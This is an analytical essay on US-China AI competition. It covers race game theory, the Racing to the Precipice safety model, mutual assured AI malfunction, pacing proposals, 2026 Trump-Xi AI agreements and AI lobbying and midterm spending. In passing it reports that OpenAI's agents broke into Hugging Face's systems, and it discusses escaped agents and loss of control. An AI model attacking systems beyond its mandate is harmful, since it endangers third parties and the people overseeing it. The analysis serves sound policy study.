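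Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal, so nobody can win a race for GDP. They think the only goal that fits AI is a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate all rivals together. If no such advantage is available, a country that comes second can catch up and has much less to fear from losing. The space race also had a clear goal, but the Soviet Union lost little except prestige when Americans landed on the Moon.

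In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. Washington later treated access to a model as a strategic export, at least for a few weeks in June 2026. But Chinese companies still publish models only months behind the best, and a government racing for a decisive advantage would have good reason to stop them. At the end of 2026, the contest looks like fierce commercial competition with some features of an arms race. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore still have most of their reasons to hurry if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement.

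### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack, a problem known as the security dilemma. When one arms for its own safety, the other feels less safe and arms too, and both may finish worse off than they began. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

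AI does badly on the second test. A model that finds flaws in a browser so that the browser's maker can fix them can also build attacks that exploit them. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could say the same about American models with at least as much reason, since the American models are more capable.

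It is also hard to know who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. A state that was losing ground might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, to be sure of striking back. The Soviet Union's earlier "dead hand" system automated part of that decision.

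Fearon's case that nuclear weapons would survive an AI-assisted attack is only partly reassuring, because leaders must also believe it under pressure. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose the United States and China each choose between slowing down and racing. In the tables below, higher numbers mean better outcomes, and the American result comes first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent how supporters of racing see the choice:

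| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and get 2, when both would get 3 if they slowed down. A promise to slow down is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

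Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is a different game, which they call a trust dilemma:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that races alone now gets a payoff of only 2, because it risks a war, an AI it cannot control and the collapse of its own political system. Each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too. But both sides racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone gets nothing.

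Neither side needs to be very sure that the other will slow down in order to do so itself. If the United States puts the chance that China will slow down at *q*, slowing down is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Slowing down is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50%. Each side needs less trust in the other to hold back when the consequences of racing are worse.

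Which table is more accurate depends mainly on whether a country that wins alone would be better off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't quite settle this. After arguing that a race would be dangerous and a decisive advantage hard to get, they score racing alone and mutual restraint equally, at 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table racing never does worse than slowing down, and it does better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their conclusion requires the stronger assumption that winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. They do mention a reason to believe this, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

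The level of risk can turn one game into the other. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who always take precautions get 59 points each. A reckless developer gets 121.6 points against a careful one, and two reckless developers get 68 each, but only if they avoid disaster. A careful developer facing a reckless one gets 5.4. The best choice then depends on the risk that recklessness ends in disaster:

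- Below 51.5%, recklessness pays whatever the other developer does.
- Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each developer does best by copying the other, as in the trust dilemma.
- Above 92.1%, precautions always pay.

These thresholds are high because the prize is large, and they would change with its size. The game may also be less dangerous than a race to superintelligence, because only the reckless developer loses its points in a disaster. If a disaster hit everyone, a developer that took precautions while its rival did not would have little protection, and two reckless developers might have no reason to become cautious at any level of risk.

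The experiment's main finding was that falling behind pushes players towards unsafe development. It was an idealised game, and governments may behave differently. Still, the finding suggests a drawback to American policies that try to keep China behind. A bigger lead could make the follower more reckless, even though it could also allow the leader to be more careful.

### A model of cutting corners

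*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

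A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

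- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the follower.
- It can overtake. It has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so this is worth just under *s* − *D*.

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − *D*. Rearranging gives *e* × *s* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more.

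For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If it chose 0.6, the follower would overtake, because its expected payoff would be nearly 0.30 from overtaking but only 0.24 from staying behind. If enmity is only 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, and there is no risk.

Halving enmity therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. This gives some support both to people who want a large American lead and to people who want better relations with China, but a single policy can affect both the lead and enmity. If export controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the risk would still be 50%.

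Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. If the companies pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, an enmity of 0.6 acts like 0.3, and the risk in the example disappears. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the same enmity acts like 0.375, and a 20% risk remains. Making the winner pay would be difficult, because a company that owed the money might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. It would be even harder to hold a state to such a promise once it had gained a decisive advantage.

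Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the danger. Suppose two teams have full enmity and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams that don't know any capabilities, it is 80%.

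The teams in the model cannot negotiate agreements, which are the main reason governments want to inspect each other, so this result is weaker evidence against inspections and published test scores than it seems. Teams also choose only once and cannot steal, sabotage or respond to a rival's actions. Precautions only slow them down, better safety research cannot reduce that delay, and no customer or court punishes a reckless company. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity between teams. The model's percentages are not forecasts of real risk. The more durable lesson is that a narrow lead is most dangerous between rivals who hate to see each other win.

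### When the reasons to race are reasons not to

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman respond by accepting the premises behind that idea, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous, even for the country most likely to win.

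The first danger is war. A government that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres and chip factories behind the leading country's AI project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the premises. It could also try to keep the project secret, but a project of the necessary size is unlikely to stay secret. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself, but then the leader couldn't count on winning.

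The leading country might also lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. The military advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Such rapid improvement would leave the least time to make the AI safe. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who controlled it could use it against their own country's institutions.

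This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be powerful enough to defeat China but doesn't expect it to endanger the United States. But it doesn't show what a government should do if it thinks its rival will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they build it.

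To avoid that outcome, each side needs a way to check on the other. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Research that Katzke and Futerman cite suggests this is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need huge data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide more evidence.

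That was more plausible when Katzke and Futerman wrote it in late 2024 than it is now. OpenAI sells models to the public and also uses its own agents for AI research. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used, which companies and armies would both want to keep private. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would get harder if developers could train such a system with much less compute or across many sites.

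Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach the same broader conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for states to restrain their rivals without a treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. Under MAIM, if one state tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and bombing the data centres only as a last resort. The threat of this response is meant to deter states from trying.

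The proposal is attractive mainly because it works without trust. States only have to believe that their rivals are frightened enough to act and able to do enough damage. A cyberattack that delays a project by a few weeks would also do little harm compared with a race or a war. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several problems.

Sabotage would probably only delay progress. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, and developers might eventually be able to train dangerous systems without a large, visible data centre. AI could also help its developers fix security flaws. If the most advanced projects became very hard to hack, the only threat rivals could still make might be a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state.

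Another danger is that a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there, especially if the rival had started to hide its work. Deterrence also requires everyone to know which projects would provoke an attack. Drawing that line is much harder than recognising a nuclear launch, because AI capabilities keep changing.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to strike back, whereas under MAIM a state has to be willing to strike first, in peacetime, because of something its rival is building. Strategists call this a preventive attack.

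To launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI, a government would have to believe that it was about to suffer a huge loss of power, that the attack would prevent this, and that it could survive the response. Governments rarely believe all three when the opponent is strong. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, although China did not yet have a bomb. Today the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders would be acting on a disputed prediction about software. Limited sabotage seems plausible, but relying on it to keep the peace would be risky.

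### Whether a lead can be spent on safety

Aschenbrenner and others argue for a lead partly because the leader could slow down near the end of the race to make its AI safe. In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to ask for something like this. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

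In November 2026, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of frontier models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The plan would also let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

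The effect of that wait depends on the size of the American lead. If American research stopped completely for 90 days while Chinese research continued, the three-month lead on Raschka's index would be gone. If the lead is instead the eight to ten months found on secret tests, one such wait would erase about a third of it, and three would erase nearly all.

These are upper limits, because the company's staff and older models would keep working during the wait. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have less to copy if new ones came out more slowly. The United States would still have all its chips, which Parrack considers the more important advantage. One or two waits look manageable, at least while AI speeds up research only moderately. Waiting with every generation of models would be harder unless China did something similar.

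Slowing down is useful only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research tools, so slower AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously even though they oppose racing. The argument is a better objection to a general pause than to Amodei's plan, under which researchers could spend the waiting period testing the new model.

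*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from Amodei's September appeal and offers an explanation for why the leading companies might not slow down even if their heads all want to. It considers two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. The danger depends on how far their models get ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company might prefer that both slow down, but it keeps racing if it expects the other to.

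Companies in this model are more likely to pace themselves if they are patient, if the danger is greater, and if safety research moves faster. But a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have models more powerful than the ones they sell. Outside evaluators, as in Amodei's plan, could help address this secrecy.

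*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also distinguishes three reasons a company might move too fast: it may care more about gains today than losses later, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, and it may fear that a rival will take the prize. An assurance that competitors will slow down addresses only the third. Law would have to address the first two, which would exist even if China had no AI companies.

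Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Vance had warned of the same danger in Paris. That is a fair worry about the audits and resident evaluators. But the waiting period and the power to block training would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Congress could exempt small developers. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of his plan, but it isn't evidence about whether a 90-day wait would make a disaster less likely.

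The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Good internal controls might prevent some accidents, but a company that expects its rivals to race still has the same reason to hurry.

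### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. After the May meeting, China's foreign ministry announced a planned dialogue on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on both development and governance, Xinhua reported. In July the two sides were planning talks for September, which would be their first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

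The September summit in Washington produced the firmest commitments, because both governments put them in writing. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement also included the channel and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

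The White House did not define an incident, and it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other when one occurred (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An escaped agent that attacked a foreign bank would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear whether either government would report a dangerous model still inside one of its own laboratories.

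Such a channel could help in a crisis. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. That would reduce one danger of the security dilemma, but it would not let either government check how fast the other was developing AI.

American officials also made clear that they wanted the talks to cover little. Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

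In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That phrase covers the whole relationship and doesn't commit either side to anything specific on AI.

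Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

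Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but might be allowed under the other two. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to pressing a button to approve the computer's recommendation.

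In November 2024 the White House put a narrower agreement in writing, announcing that President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and could put the wider agreement in writing there if it is what Bessent described.

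## The China race as an argument in American politics

American companies and officials also invoke China to win arguments at home. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the remark in a summary of *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. They trace the idea of an AI race from 2017 through congressional testimony, company submissions, white papers and advertisements, and argue that companies used it first to resist regulation and then to sell AI to the military. Under President Biden, supporters of chip controls also relied on the idea, and under Trump it became a reason to remove rules.

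Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has interests in this debate. The foundation works on catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, also edits Transformer. The article nevertheless traces part of the race story to RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where the foundation has funded research.

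### Who used the argument, and for what

| When | Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in federal funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Chinese companies would overtake restricted American ones | Room to develop features such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A federal commission led by Eric Schmidt | The United States was unprepared for China's progress | Five times as much military spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
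| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | The bill's defeat |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan for the new president |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Authoritarian Chinese AI might prevail | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

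Zuckerberg testified to the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features, but said that Americans had to be free to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. An Associated Press photograph of his notes shows that he had also prepared to argue, if a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

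The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. The bill's opponents had warned about China, but the veto doesn't show that this warning persuaded him.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House and used it to support every proposal, according to Transformer. It argued that national security required letting developers train models on copyrighted works. The argument has some logic, since a Chinese developer may use the same books without permission. But the same reasoning would justify excusing American companies from almost any burden that their Chinese rivals don't face.

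Military suppliers such as Scale AI and Palantir, a data-analysis company, cited competition with China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The lobbying may have helped, but the Pentagon was already worried about China and might have bought the software anyway.

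Politicians sometimes used competition with China to justify a decision after it had been made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right, but Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1 can hardly have been the reason for it.

Opponents of regulation also use China as a warning of where regulation leads. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often invoked national rivalry and linked unrestricted development to American values. Several senators made the same connection, and one witness cautioned them against copying China's state-driven approach. This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation makes a country lose the race, because China's AI industry is heavily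 regulated and only months behind. The comparison isn't exact, since many Chinese rules control political content and do little to make models safer.

### Whether cutting rules makes the country safer

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the race narrative shields those companies from regulation. Once officials treat a company's success as a national interest, the institute said, the company can present any demand for accountability as an attack on the country. It also becomes "too strategically important" to fail, so it can expect help if its investments go wrong. The institute's examples include campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

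AI Now has good evidence that companies used the argument, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. The main federal privacy bill of 2022, for example, stalled largely because it would have overridden California's stronger law. Invoking China also does not always get a proposal passed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

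Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing for security, and asks whether removing safety rules helps. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice". It has three premises:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would.

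A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a rule delays American developers by *m* months, and each month of lead is worth *v* to national security. The rule also reduces the probability of a disaster by *r*, and the disaster would cost *H*. The rule makes the country safer if

*r* × *H* > *m* × *v*

If the disaster would be as bad as losing 100 months of lead, and the rule makes it two percentage points less likely, the rule is worth a delay of up to two months. Abiri argues that *v* and *m* are smaller than supporters of deregulation think, and that *r* × *H* is larger.

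On the value of a lead, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The lead is still short enough to support his argument, unless AI starts to dramatically speed up its own development. Fast copying also creates a problem for regulation, because a rule that binds only American laboratories can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model with the same dangerous ability half a year later.

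Abiri's case that rules cause little delay relies partly on research into environmental law. Reviews of that research find that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. Companies also say that clear rules reduce uncertainty about what a court might later punish. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI, where the delay depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees a few weeks, while a compulsory waiting period directly delays the use of a new model.

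Abiri describes the security benefits of oversight over three periods. Rules could first limit cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then keep AI from helping small groups make biological weapons, and eventually help people keep control of AGI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the general point that a country's own laboratories can endanger its security. Abiri's argument works well against removing rules wholesale, but it can't establish that any particular rule would prevent enough harm to justify its burdens.

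### Sincere belief and self-interest

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, US Air Force officers, who wanted more missiles, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of its own. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. Altman's 2017 claim about an "AGI Manhattan Project" may have been similar. An intelligence official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

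A claim that helps the person making it can still be true, however, and many people who promote the race seem to believe in it. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who found Biden's officials "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from reaching advanced AI first. This isn't conclusive, because officials who brief reporters still hope to influence what they write. The chip controls those officials imposed are better evidence, since they cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales and are hard to explain as a favour to the industry.

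The industry doesn't have a single interest in the race. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic wants to keep them from China. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, agrees with Anthropic. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and argues that Washington should preserve that advantage. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen 2026) reports that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing in April 2026 called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where its chairman described chip smuggling as a pervasive threat. At that hearing, the race was a reason for more government control of business. AI Now concedes that the race has become "a double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle.

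Each company's position on chips still suits its business, because Nvidia sells them and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. The 2026 calls to slow down are harder to explain by business interest. Altman backed Amodei's September appeal only eighteen months after OpenAI had used China to support every item on its list. A company that cared only about beating rivals would not usually ask for outside evaluators with access to its laboratories, although a leading company could benefit from freezing the field while it is ahead.

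China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and has already withheld essential minerals to win a dispute, and Chinese models can exploit flaws in software that millions of Americans use. These facts are the strongest case for concern about China, and they give the American government good reason to care about staying ahead, whether or not AGI arrives and whatever motivates the lobbyists and others who make the argument.

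NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, warns that American courts would make companies obey agreed limits on AI, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind, the paper argues, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. The paper compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weaker one to domestic safety rules, which can prevent accidents in American laboratories whether or not China has similar rules.

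Critics of the race story often grant that the competition is real. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that Washington has genuine strategic concerns but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that American companies are mostly racing each other to AGI, and that Chinese leaders describe their aims differently. If so, the race story is a much better argument for ordinary policies to stay competitive than for taking large risks to arrive first.

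Describing AI competition as a race could also help cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

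### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It also wants light national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

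Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The table combines results from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

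| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including an allied group's spending | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
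| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

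Each network got the result it wanted in two of its five races here. Both cared most about Bores because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law regulating frontier AI developers. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The $8 million was therefore poorly spent if the aim was to deter other politicians from supporting regulation.

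In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the AI super PACs' money against her opponent, Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by more than four points. Sledge found that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign-finance watchdog, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

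The election results are a poor test of the China argument. Chow (2026) noted in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Local anger about data centres also had little to do with foreign policy. Some of the advertising was partisan. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group whose preferred candidate lost, warned Kansans that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit".

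The industry may also have more influence than its defeats in close races suggest. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White argues that technology super PACs give money to near-certain winners partly to buy or reward loyalty. Those winners will vote on federal AI rules, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

### What the public thinks

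Industry groups also take the China argument to voters. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that runs ads calling for AI to be regulated federally rather than by the states. The group doesn't have to name its donors. WIRED later found that a campaign linked to it was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In spring 2026 the head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to turn Americans against data centres.

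Americans have many reasons of their own to object, including electricity bills, noise and fear for their jobs. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that more than 75% had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their communities (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

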